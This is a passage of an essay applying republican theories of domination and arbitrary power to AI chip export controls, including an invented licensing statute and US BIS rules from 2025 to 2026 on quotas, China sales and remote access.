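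This distinction also answers the difficulty about popular control. In a country with a strong tradition of protest, people know that others will join them against a government that breaks the constitution, so they are a capable team for that purpose. If someone tried to rouse the same crowd against a harmless neighbour, the crowd would more likely turn on the person rousing it. Simpson had objected that norms protect people only if others choose to enforce them, so the person protected still depends on the will of others. Lovett and Pettit give norms another role, which is to stop would-be attackers from finding each other.

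The reply works well for strangers in a park, but less well for small groups. Lovett and Pettit admit that three masters might find it so easy to team up that the slave would have good reason to fear them. They say he fears the probability that the masters will gain a power over him that they don't yet have. This keeps their definition intact, but it means they rely on probability whenever a coalition is close to forming, which is roughly what Carter recommends. In his 2026 paper, Pettit responds to a related objection from Kolodny, that a group's ignorance of its own strength is hardly an external constraint and is likely to end. Pettit agrees that it may well end, but says this shows only that domination is likely to begin.

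Supplier states are more like the three masters than the joggers' neighbours, because there are few of them and their officials can easily meet. Pettit now also counts any team that works from ready-made plans as a possible dominator. A crew of lifeguards, for example, would qualify if it had unlimited power to decide who may swim. Supplier states that had agreed in advance which shipments to stop, and when, would seem to fit this description.

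For much of the chip trade, though, the United States doesn't need a coalition, because it can use the foreign direct product rule by itself. Pettit distinguishes between what an existing agent can do and the mere possibility that such an agent might appear. A worldwide embargo of the buyer by states that have never discussed one is a mere possibility, whereas the US government already exists and could refuse a licence tomorrow. Simpson's argument may show that complete freedom from domination is unattainable, but it gives no reason to treat these two dangers alike.

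### Inferiority instead of unfreedom

Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, describes the republican concern with domination as "an unstable amalgam" of two concerns, one about protection from invasion and the other about social hierarchy. He thinks the slave of a kind master has a complaint because he has a superior, and that an account of freedom focused on what the master might do misses this. Having less power than someone doesn't always make a person inferior. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks an inequality of power is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape.

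Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can be superior or inferior to one another, so a buyer state could not complain of being inferior to a supplier state, though the buyer's citizens might have a complaint of their own. As Pettit reports, Kolodny says that a state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", and that citizens can object to standing below the people who make its decisions. This objection could extend to a hospital director whose work depends on licensing officials abroad. But Kolodny also requires a genuine relationship between the two parties, and a director who has never dealt with those officials may not have one.

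Kolodny lists conditions under which officials can exercise power without being anyone's superior. They must act for impersonal reasons and be bound by their own decisions, and the people under them must have an equal opportunity to influence those decisions and be able to hold the officials to account. Foreign chip users have no such influence. The condition that officials be bound by their own decisions demands a lot of a supplier state that restricts dangerous research abroad. If it let its own laboratories do the same research, foreign scientists could reasonably complain that it treated them as inferiors, even if the research was dangerous.

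Kolodny's view also covers a complaint about inequality between buyers, which is separate from the supplier's power over any one of them. He imagines a society where drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers but never to black ones. He says these refusals don't interfere with anyone's choice but leave black hitchhikers with less power than white ones for no good reason. A supplier that sorted countries into trusted and untrusted groups on poor evidence might give citizens of the untrusted ones a similar grievance, even if they had no particular claim to chips.

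Pettit's main reply to Kolodny is that goodwill should not be enough to solve the problem. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, Nora would have no problem if Torvald were entirely well disposed towards her and perhaps regretted his legal power, even though he still had it. She could also end her inferiority by refusing to be submissive, which seems to make her partly to blame for it. By the same reasoning, a supplier could solve the problem by being tactful, or a buyer could solve it by being less timid. This is a serious weakness if the concern is a cut-off, because tact does not keep a data centre supplied with chips.

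Both complaints can be sound, because slavery was wrong in several ways. Kolodny better explains why a minister might resent having to plead for a licence that a neighbouring country gets automatically, but he has less to say about the hospitals that would lose their computing power. If he is right, supplier states should worry less about how much power they hold over other states and more about whether they treat foreigners as equals in their rules. They would have reason to bind their own developers by the same limits and to judge each application on evidence.

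### What is left if only risk counts

Carter and Kramer's view is the easiest for a supplier state to satisfy, because the state can keep all its power as long as it is unlikely to use it. But much of the critique still holds on their view. A buyer can lose freedom even if every shipment arrives, because a cut-off is possible and because avoiding one means giving up other policies. A supplier's present goodwill is weak evidence of how it will act over the next ten years. Remote controls on installed chips reduce the buyer's freedom further, since a 1% chance of losing every processor closes off more options than a 1% chance of losing the next delivery.

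On this view, a right to challenge the supplier is valuable only insofar as it lowers the risk of a cut-off, so the supplier's power over buyers is not enough to show that they need one. Suppose an appeal route halved the yearly chance of a cut-off. For the buyer facing a 30% yearly risk, the chance of ten uninterrupted years would rise from 2.8% to about 20%. For the buyer facing a 1% yearly risk, it would rise from 90% to 95%, and its parliament might reasonably prefer a discount on the chips.

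## What makes a supplier state's power arbitrary?

The data-centre example assumed that the buyer had no control over the supplier's licensing officials. A real licensing office usually works under a statute, and its officials are accountable to someone. Republican theorists agree that arbitrary power dominates, but they disagree about which constraints stop power from being arbitrary, so they can reach different conclusions about whether a well-run office dominates the buyer.

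Republicans don't use "arbitrary" in its everyday sense of random or unfair, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry, by the political theorist Frank Lovett. Predictable power can still be arbitrary. A slave who has learned to predict his master's moods is no freer for it, and a buyer that could guess every licensing decision would be no freer either. Discretion doesn't make power arbitrary by itself. The US Congress gives the Federal Reserve broad discretion, and Lovett sees no loss of freedom as long as the bank answers to a publicly understood account of its goals and the means it may use. He also refuses to define arbitrary power as unjust power, because that would turn a theory of freedom into a general theory of the human good.

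Lovett now prefers the word "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary". According to Effert's (2024) review of his book *The Well-Ordered Republic*, he thinks "arbitrary" wrongly suggests unpredictability or unfairness, and draws attention to how someone uses a power when republicans object to the power itself. The new word leaves open who or what must control the power. Lovett's *What counts as arbitrary power?* and Samuel Arnold and John Harris's *What Is Arbitrary Power?* (2017) address this problem, and Ahmed's *Arbitrary Power* (2024) has since proposed understanding arbitrary power through the figure of the tyrant, a caricature with stock character traits. Three answers matter most for chips: something must force the powerful party to track the interests of those it affects, public rules must constrain it, or those affected must share control over it.

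### An invented licensing law

Suppose the supplier state replaces its officials' open-ended power with a statute. Any foreign buyer may import up to 1,000 advanced processors a year without a licence. For an order of 1,000 to 10,000, the licensing office must grant a licence within 60 days if the data centre passes a security inspection with public criteria. Nobody may export more than 10,000 a year to one buyer. The office publishes its reasons for every decision, and its officials are honest. An independent auditor checks their work and takes them to court if they depart from the statute. But foreign governments had no part in writing the law, and they have no right to comment on it, bring a case or appeal.

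The buyer's order for 4,000 processors falls in the middle band. Its data centre passes the inspection, and the licence arrives on time.

### Power that has to track interests

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit held that power is not arbitrary if something forces its holder to track the interests of the people it affects. His *Republicanism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2003) specifies which interests count. A state does not dominate its citizens if they can make it track the "avowed or readily avowable interests" they share. These are interests that people declare, or would readily declare, so a government can't invent them on the people's behalf.

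The invented law arguably passes this interest test. Citizens of the buyer state would readily say they want to keep careless users from getting systems that can design pathogens. If the legislature chose the limits for that purpose, the limits that officials must apply serve an interest the buyer shares.

The opposing argument is that nothing forced the legislature to choose such limits. It could have set the cap of 10,000 to keep foreign rivals of its own AI companies small, and the office would have applied that cap just as faithfully, so a buyer whom the cap suits is only lucky. This seems the better reading, because Pettit's definition depends on the word "forced". But the test then requires some way to make the people who set the limits take foreigners' interests into account, and the obvious way is to give foreigners a say.

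A supplier might prefer to claim that its power is harmless as long as it serves buyers' real interests, even if nothing forces it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry denies that Pettit ever defined arbitrariness by whether power is just or legitimate, though it concedes that some passages from 1997 may have given that impression. Accepting the supplier's claim would also imply that a slave with a kind master is free.

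### Power under public rules

In Lovett's own view, power is non-arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals reliably control it and everyone concerned knows what they are. These constraints must remain effective across a wide range of changes in circumstances. Who wrote them does not affect whether the power is arbitrary.

The licensing office passes this rules test. Its limits are public, and the auditor and the courts would enforce them even if the office fell into hostile hands. Lovett and Sean Ingham propose a test for adequate control, which Effert calls contested. They imagine every type of person who might hold the power, from one who doesn't care what the other party does to one who wants to frustrate every choice. Control is adequate when everyone can ignore the types who would find it rational to interfere despite that control. For example, an employer needs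 to know what sort of husband an applicant has if husbands decide whether their wives may take jobs, but not if women decide for themselves.

A bank considering a loan to the data centre could apply the same check. Under the supplier's old system, the bank would have wanted to know who ran the licensing office and what they thought of the buyer. The statute makes that unnecessary, but the bank would still want to know who was likely to win the supplier's next election, because a new majority could rewrite the statute.

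Effert reports that Lovett thinks the power to make and change laws can itself be a form of domination, and that he calls this the most vexed problem in republican theory. Lovett thinks the problem remains even in a perfect democracy, since a majority can always change the law. This domination may be worth accepting if everyone can take part and the resulting laws reduce domination elsewhere. But the buyer's citizens take no part in the supplier's elections. So even on Lovett's theory, the statute frees the buyer from domination by the licensing office but not by the legislature.

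The rules test also permits very harsh rules. If the statute banned all exports to the southern hemisphere, and the office applied the ban without exception, the office would still pass. Lovett accepts in his encyclopedia entry that people whose community regulated their lives in minute detail, but always by known rules, would have extensive freedom from arbitrary power and hardly any freedom of choice. He can still condemn the export ban as unfair or needlessly restrictive, since he doesn't think non-domination is the only thing that matters. Southern governments might reasonably reply that having no say in the ban was part of what was wrong with it.

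### Power under shared control

By 2012, in *On the People's Terms*, Pettit was defining non-arbitrary power by who controls it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his drinks-cupboard example, Andrea gives Bob the keys and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her at midnight, he interferes with her, but on her instructions, and she can end the arrangement the next day. A buyer state would be in Andrea's position if it had asked the supplier to hold up shipments to the buyer's companies until they passed a security check, and could withdraw the request. Under the invented law, no buyer made such a request.

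According to Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, citizens must share equally in control over what the state does in their name, but they don't each have to consent to its decisions or direct it collectively. His 2016 paper adds that majority rule is not enough, because a permanent minority would experience the majority's decisions as somebody else's will. Officials can have some discretion, provided that people can oppose them, and if necessary dismiss them, to make them abandon policies that conflict with standards everyone accepts.

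The invented law fails this control test because buyers can neither influence the standards nor challenge a decision. Their position resembles that of the American colonists in 1766, which Pettit discusses in the 2019 chapter. The British Parliament withdrew the Stamp Act after the colonists complained, but at the same time it passed the Declaratory Act, which asserted its "full power and authority" to make laws for them. Parliament could therefore still impose another tax whenever it liked. Similarly, if buyers complained about the cap and the supplier raised it to 20,000 processors, they could buy more chips but would have no more control over the law than before.

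### Changing one feature at a time

The verdicts below are on the licensing office. Each of the changed versions differs from the original law in one respect.

| Version of the law | Must the office track buyers' interests? | Do public rules constrain it? | Do buyers share control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Hostile officials | Disputed | Yes | No |
| No auditor or courts | No | No | No |
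| Office can change the limits at will | No | No | No |
| Secret reasons | Probably not | Doubtful | No |
| Buyers help set the limits and can appeal | Probably | Yes | Yes |

The table would be the same if hostile officials replaced honest ones, because the auditor and the courts hold both to the statute. Honest officials would make better use of any discretion the inspection leaves them, but republicans don't count on their honesty. Pettit argues that even virtue isn't a sufficient check. A virtuous ruler would behave well even without an incentive such as wanting historians to think well of him, which might be the only reason a merely benevolent ruler does so. But virtuous people can become corrupt or have moments of weakness, so their subjects still depend on their will. If the supplier kept its honest officials but abolished the auditor and the courts, the office would fail the rules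 test even if every decision came out the same.

If the office could change the limits at will, the statute would no longer constrain it. Secrecy is a less clear case. A buyer can tell that something is wrong if the office blocks an order for 800 processors, because such orders need no licence, but the buyer can't tell whether the office judged its security inspection fairly. The auditor might catch an unfair judgement, but Pettit's 2003 entry treats public reasons as an important constraint in themselves, because people can challenge their relevance and strength.

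Giving buyers a say improves the verdict on control only if their say constrains the supplier. If the office had to invite and read comments from foreign governments but could then do as it pleased, buyers would have some influence but no control. In the last row of the table, buyers and the supplier set the limits together, neither side can outvote the other, and a joint panel can overturn refusals. This arrangement would probably satisfy the interest test as well, because buyers could insist on their own view of their interests.

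Having each buyer sign a statement accepting the law would help much less. Lovett holds in *The Well-Ordered Republic* that people can be dominated even if they consented to it. Consent alone also gives a buyer no way to correct the office later.

Shared control can also exist without fixed rules. Suppose the joint panel dropped the numerical limits and decided every order on its merits. Buyers would still share control, but the panel would fail the rules test because no government could predict whether it would get its chips. So neither test is a stricter version of the other.

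### How states could share control

Pettit looks to international organisations rather than proposing that foreigners vote in the supplier's elections. In the 2016 paper, he says that these organisations should base their policies and procedures on common standards that all member states can recognise. Otherwise they may dominate their own members. He also warns that strong states may have undue influence over the organisations, so weaker states may need to combine against the strong ones instead of relying on international protection.

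Pettit adds that international interventions should rest on standards that states currently recognise, and not merely on "contestable ideals". If the same principle applies to licences, a supplier can refuse chips for work on biological weapons, which an international treaty prohibits. It has a weaker case for refusing chips because its own experts think any cluster of more than 10,000 processors is dangerous. The experts may be right, however, and states can take years to agree on a standard. A strict version of Pettit's principle could stop a supplier from acting on a new danger until it was too late. A supplier could reasonably act first in an emergency, but a republican would want others to be able to review the decision afterwards.

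The invented law does better than one might expect on Pettit's test of whether representatives can talk straight to each other. The buyer's ambassador could call the cap absurd at a press conference and the licence for 4,000 processors would still arrive, because the office has no power to punish rudeness. The ambassador might be more careful around legislators, who could add the buyer to a list of excluded countries next year. Pettit offers the test as an intuitive guide to how much protection is enough, since he thinks no abstract measure exists. The test can show that a buyer feels safe enough to complain, but not whether the supplier takes the complaints into account.

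Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni take a wider view of the threats in *What Is a Free State?* (2016). As summarised in Jubb's *Taking Back Control* (2023), they argue that states and their citizens can be free only in an international order that protects them from various sources of domination, through counter-power, redistribution, democratisation, constitutionalisation and regulation. For chips, counter-power could mean buyers negotiating as a bloc, and redistribution could mean helping poorer states acquire their own computing capacity. Such measures would make buyers less dependent on the supplier and give them a say in its decisions.

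Ronzoni (2024), in *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?*, argues that formal sovereignty and the absence of open interference are not enough to make a state free. A country can hold regular elections while outside pressure settles its most important decisions. For example, companies that could move abroad may get a government to weaken its labour laws without ever threatening to leave. Chip buyers could face similar pressure even if the supplier state repealed its licensing law. With production sold out, a manufacturer could put a government at the back of the queue for taxing it, and the government might drop the tax before the manufacturer made any threat. Pettit also counts multinational companies as possible dominators, so controls on only the supplier state's officials would be incomplete on his view too.

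Ronzoni's solution is not a world government but what scholars of the European Union call a demoicracy, in which separate peoples "govern together, but not as one". They would set up common institutions strong enough to protect each other's self-government, but leave the main decisions to their own parliaments. For example, a common authority over chip exports might rule on whether a supplier's refusal to sell was justified without deciding how the buyer should run its hospitals.

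Jubb doubts that institutions like these would leave domestic democracy intact. When states pass authority upwards, no single public controls it any longer, and it may end up with experts who answer to nobody in particular. Stronger members can also use a common institution for their own ends, as Wolfgang Streeck argues has happened in the eurozone. National politicians may welcome the loss of control. Peter Mair, whose work Jubb draws on, argues that European governments moved decisions to EU institutions partly because they no longer trusted their voters to decide sensibly. A minister in the buyer state could likewise avoid a difficult debate about the data centre by saying the chip authority had already settled it. The buyer's government would then share control over chips without its citizens having any say.

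### Why shared control is the better standard

Of the three tests, shared control is the most useful for judging chip oversight. The interest test can't be applied until someone decides what buyers' interests are, and the supplier is a poor choice to decide. The rules test works well against officials who misapply the law but not against legislators who rewrite it, and a supplier can harm a buyer as much by rewriting a rule as by misapplying one. *Freedom in the well ordered republic* (2025) makes a related criticism of Lovett, that he concentrates too much on whether particular choices are free and neglects whether people have the standing of free persons, equal to one another and secure against their government. A buyer that gets every delivery on time under somebody else's rules has secure choices but lacks equal standing.

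Pettit concedes that even the best existing states fall short of the control test at home, so it makes more sense to judge how much control buyers have than to expect any supplier to pass outright. In practice, this means asking whether a buyer can get a bad decision changed and whether it has any part in setting the standards behind that decision.

Lovett's rules test is still worth applying alongside Pettit's test of shared control, because a supplier could satisfy it on its own by passing a clear statute and letting its courts enforce it, while shared control needs the cooperation of other states. On Lovett's view, such a statute can end the licensing office's domination of buyers, even if the legislature's power remains a problem. Pettit would say that the statute makes the office more predictable but leaves buyers under the supplier's control. An office that can change its own limits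 at will and gives buyers no say fails both tests.

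## How much discretion do supplier states keep, and how have they used it?

BIS, the US licensing office, sets most of its own limits, whereas the office in the invented law worked within limits that only a legislature could change. BIS's limits are public and often precise, so a seller usually knows what needs a licence on a given day, but they change often. Between January 2025 and November 2026, a Malaysian company that wanted AI chips had to plan first for a national quota, then for no limit, and then for a licence.

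### How a licence decision works

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the recipient, the home country of the recipient's ultimate parent company, and the intended use. BIS grades chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832.

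If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The buyer supplies information but is not usually the applicant, and its government has no formal part in the process. If the departments disagree, a committee chaired by the Commerce Department decides, and a department that loses can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president. A 1995 executive order allows 90 days for the whole process, though the count can be paused while officials wait for information.

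Officials start from a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless they see a strong reason to approve. The Washington think tank CSIS treats the phrase as an automatic "no" in *The AI Diffusion Framework*. Under "case-by-case review", they start with no presumption, which is better for the applicant but guarantees very little. The Bureau of Industry and Security described "a discretionary case-by-case licensing policy" in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An applicant that meets every published condition has earned only consideration, whereas the office in the invented law had to grant the licence.

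BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice, and it can tell a single company by private letter that a product now needs a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit, and exempts it from the usual duty to consult the public before issuing a rule. The earlier example of an official who could withdraw approval for 4,000 processors whenever he thought best is therefore close to American practice.

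### Quotas for most of the world

The Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted security conditions. Most requirements were due to apply from 15 May.

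The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen could buy freely, and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, faced a presumption of denial. As CSIS explained, nearly every other country fell into a middle tier, where each could import 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027. An organisation there could buy up to 1,699 more without a licence if it notified BIS. A company that met strict security requirements could acquire up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027. The example data centre's order for 4,000 H100-class processors would have needed a licence and used about 8% of its country's quota.

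These numbers were clear and public, as Lovett's rules test requires, but the sorting of countries was less clear. Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported US security policy, were in the middle tier, and Switzerland was in the same tier as Yemen. CSIS inferred an "unofficial" second filter that favoured countries whose own re-export controls mirrored American ones, but a government can't easily meet an unpublished standard. Having something the United States needed may have helped the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea get into the top tier, though New Zealand got in without it.

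The quotas would also have become more restrictive as world computing capacity grew, even without a rule change. If that capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a country that filled its quota at the end of 2025 would have lost about nine-tenths of its share of world compute by the end of 2027. CSIS described the aim as keeping middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the most advanced AI. Some buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia would still have gained, because countries there had previously needed a licence for every chip.

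### A press release instead of a repeal

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that American companies and allied governments had been protesting against the rule. The announcement was good news for buyers in the middle tier, but BIS made it in a press release and left the rule in the regulations for another 18 months, so they had only BIS's word that the quotas would not return.

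BIS could suspend a rule formally, as it did in November 2025 when *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused a different rule, on the affiliates of listed companies. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the press release was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) expected little to follow, since the GAO can't make BIS enforce anything. Lovett counts a constraint only if it is effective, so the GAO's finding does not qualify.

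The press release also left doubt about an older restriction. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into the part of the regulations that BIS then stopped enforcing, and exporters asked whether it still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reported that Trump officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap in the restriction. Foreign buyers could hardly have known what the rule was if US officials disagreed about it.

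Under the guidance, bona fide data-centre operators could go on using their chips "until further notice from BIS". In republican theory, this is a clear example of freedom by permission, because BIS could withdraw it.

### Sales to China for a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier limits. Its stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. By July it had assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales, and Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

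Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales by saying he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. This is perhaps a sensible reason of national interest, but the supplier would be deliberately creating the dependence that republican theorists worry about.

Taking a share of H20 revenue does not keep the chips out of a supercomputer. If the H20 was too dangerous to sell in April, it was still too dangerous in August. If it was safe, the government was charging for permission it had no security reason to withhold. A defender could say that the government made the security judgement first and bargained over profits separately, but nobody outside the negotiations could check that because the terms were never set out in a public rule.

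In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its review policy on 15 January 2026, in a notice that took effect the day it was published. Chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS said the change would secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. The conditions it listed do not include a payment. The government instead arranged to collect its 25% through a tariff on chips that pass through the United States for testing.

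The listed conditions require an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment and the customer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An exporter can send China no more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. It must also show that the sale won't delay any American order or take factory capacity away from American customers.

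Nobody has to show that the sale won't delay an order from anywhere else. With production sold out, the hospital data centre in the earlier example could lose its place in the queue to a Chinese company, and BIS would have no duty to consider that. The licensing office must track only Americans' interests, as one would expect of an American law. On the stricter reading of Pettit's interest test, this rule fails more clearly than the invented law did.

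Oddly, the rule also let BIS consider a Chinese company's application for H200s in Shanghai case by case, while the company's subsidiary in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial for the same chips. BIS may have had reason to worry more about chips it could not track in a third country, but the difference is hard to explain by who would use them.

### The order that withdrew two AI models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same body of law to finished AI models. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, it ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without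 warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

The official concern was cyber security. Anthropic had said that an early version of its strongest model had found serious flaws in all the leading operating systems and browsers without human help, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that this ability reportedly prompted the order. The evidence was new and serious, and a full consultation might have taken too long. But it doesn't explain why the order treated a hospital in Canada the same as a hostile intelligence service. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the order came on 12 June and the models returned on 1 July, less than three weeks later.

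A chip licence gives a supplier less immediate power than control over access to hosted models does. If BIS had stopped a delivery of processors, those already installed would have kept working, but users of models on somebody else's computers lost them at once. Users in closely allied countries lost access along with everyone else, although those countries had been in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, with almost unrestricted access to chips.

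### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's most far-reaching recent rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent advanced processors they could not import, using them over the internet in data centres abroad. BIS had held since 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It narrowed that position sharply in November 2026. BIS said it feared that Chinese companies and others would use rented chips to train models that could help develop weapons of mass destruction or assist cyber-espionage and disinformation.

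A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold in H200s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That is about 95 servers of eight chips each. If each chip were at the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 TPP, the limit would be 571 chips. Morrison Foerster point out that operators must add up the capacity of linked data centres, so they can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between two connected sites. BIS exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media because it thinks they pose less of a threat.

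The rule also covers chips that a buyer already owns. Suppose the example data centre has 4,000 H200s and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. It imported every chip lawfully, and under BIS's old position it could rent them to anyone who was not otherwise barred. It now has 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". It would not need a licence if it cut the rental to 757 chips or fewer. Any data centre that wants the next generation of chips has a strong reason to comply, so BIS can enforce the rule without a switch inside the hardware.

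The 90 days give operators some time to adjust, and a government is entitled to change its position on a loophole. But BIS has also commented on the legality of past remote-access arrangements, and Morrison Foerster calls some of those statements "contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion may therefore have to worry about its past rentals as well as its future ones.

#### Five countries and an American exemption

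The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up with someone else. Singapore answered that it does not condone companies using the country to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The secretary of commerce can add any other country after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Neither has to agree, and the country itself has no vote.

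Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt in all five countries, provided that monthly reports go to the government (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The security case for this is that American prosecutors can reach an American company more easily than a foreign one. But it also means that a public hospital in Malaysia needs a licence to own an H200, while an American cloud company can install thousands nearby without one and rent them to the hospital. A country that responds by renting will depend on American companies as well as on the American government.

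BIS also announced that it "will be actively monitoring for countries that tolerate evasion". It threatened such countries with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export-control system, and it threatened the companies involved with temporary export bans or a place on the Entity List. This is close to what Pettit calls invigilation. The import restrictions go well beyond chips. They could hurt a country's farmers or clothing factories because its customs service missed a shipment of servers. "Tolerate" is also vague. A government might fail to stop smuggling because it profits from it or because it has too few inspectors, and BIS would decide which explanation applied.

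#### Who wrote the rule

In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Neither the Treasury nor the National Security Council is among the four departments that normally review chip licences.

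Who drafted a rule may not matter for the rules test, because a published rule constrains exporters either way. It matters more for control, because a buyer state that spent years explaining its customs system to BIS had been talking to officials who did not draft the rule, and yet another part of the government could make the next change.

The November rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, so middle-tier countries no longer have a chip quota. But BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips, as Morrison Foerster notes, and the United States can still impose a quota. The British Parliament made a similar retreat in 1766, when it repealed the Stamp Act but declared that it still had the right to make laws binding the American colonies.

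### How the other supplier states decide

The Dutch government decides case by case whether to license exports of ASML's advanced machines, under EU law on goods with military uses and a national measure that took effect in September 2023. Japan's trade ministry has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, with easier terms for 42 countries and regions. Neither measure names China as its target. Both followed a January 2023 agreement with the United States, and the three governments did not publish its terms.

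American pressure on Japan and the Netherlands works partly through American law. In October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to some older ASML machines. A year later the Dutch government added two of those models to its own list, and ASML went back to applying to The Hague for its licences instead of Washington. When the United States wrote a new foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had comparable controls. Both countries keep the power to decide as long as they decide roughly as Washington would. Dutch ministers say they act on their own view of national security, which may well be true but would be hard to tell from outside.

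Taiwan has its own list of strategic goods and restricted buyers. It added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in June 2025, nearly five years after American rules stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei. In September 2025, Taiwan also announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa over a dispute unrelated to AI. South Africa was pressing Taiwan to move its representative office out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the restrictions within days.

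South Korea's trade ministry also licenses exports of strategic goods, but the country's memory makers must follow American controls as well. Since December 2024, those controls have covered high-bandwidth memory made in South Korea and sold to China. In August 2025, the United States withdrew the standing permissions that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese factories, and it later replaced them with one-year approvals. Every AI chip designer needs the memory these two companies make, yet the companies can't be sure from one year to the next that their Chinese factories will be able to buy American equipment.

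All four governments have discretion of their own, and Taiwan's quarrel with South Africa shows that a smaller supplier can misuse it. But the United States can often override or pre-empt their decisions, and they can't easily do the same to it. Winning over the Dutch or the Koreans would therefore give a buyer only limited protection.

### Which changes answered new evidence?

A supplier state's decision can rest on good evidence and still be arbitrary in the republican sense if nothing would have stopped the state from acting without it. Evidence still matters because it shows whether officials were responding to a danger or to something else.

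| Decision | What had changed beforehand | Does it explain the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Country tiers, January 2025 | Growing concern about chips reaching China through third countries | Partly; the sorting of countries looks discretionary |
| Quotas dropped, May 2025 | A new president, and protests from companies and allies | No new evidence of lower risk |
| H20 restricted, then sold for a 15% share, April to August 2025 | Very little about the chip | No |
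| H200 review eased, January 2026 | Nvidia had released stronger chips | Partly |
| Anthropic order, June 2026 | A model found critical flaws in widely used software | Yes for some control, no for its breadth |
| Remote access and five countries, November 2026 | Evidence of large-scale renting and smuggling | Yes for a rule, less so for its terms |

The November rule is the hardest to classify because there was plenty of evidence that chips or their computing power were reaching China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) presents data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. The trade data that Epoch AI listed in September pointed to smuggling through Malaysia. Renting was also publicly known by early 2025, when CSIS reported that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia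 by 2027.

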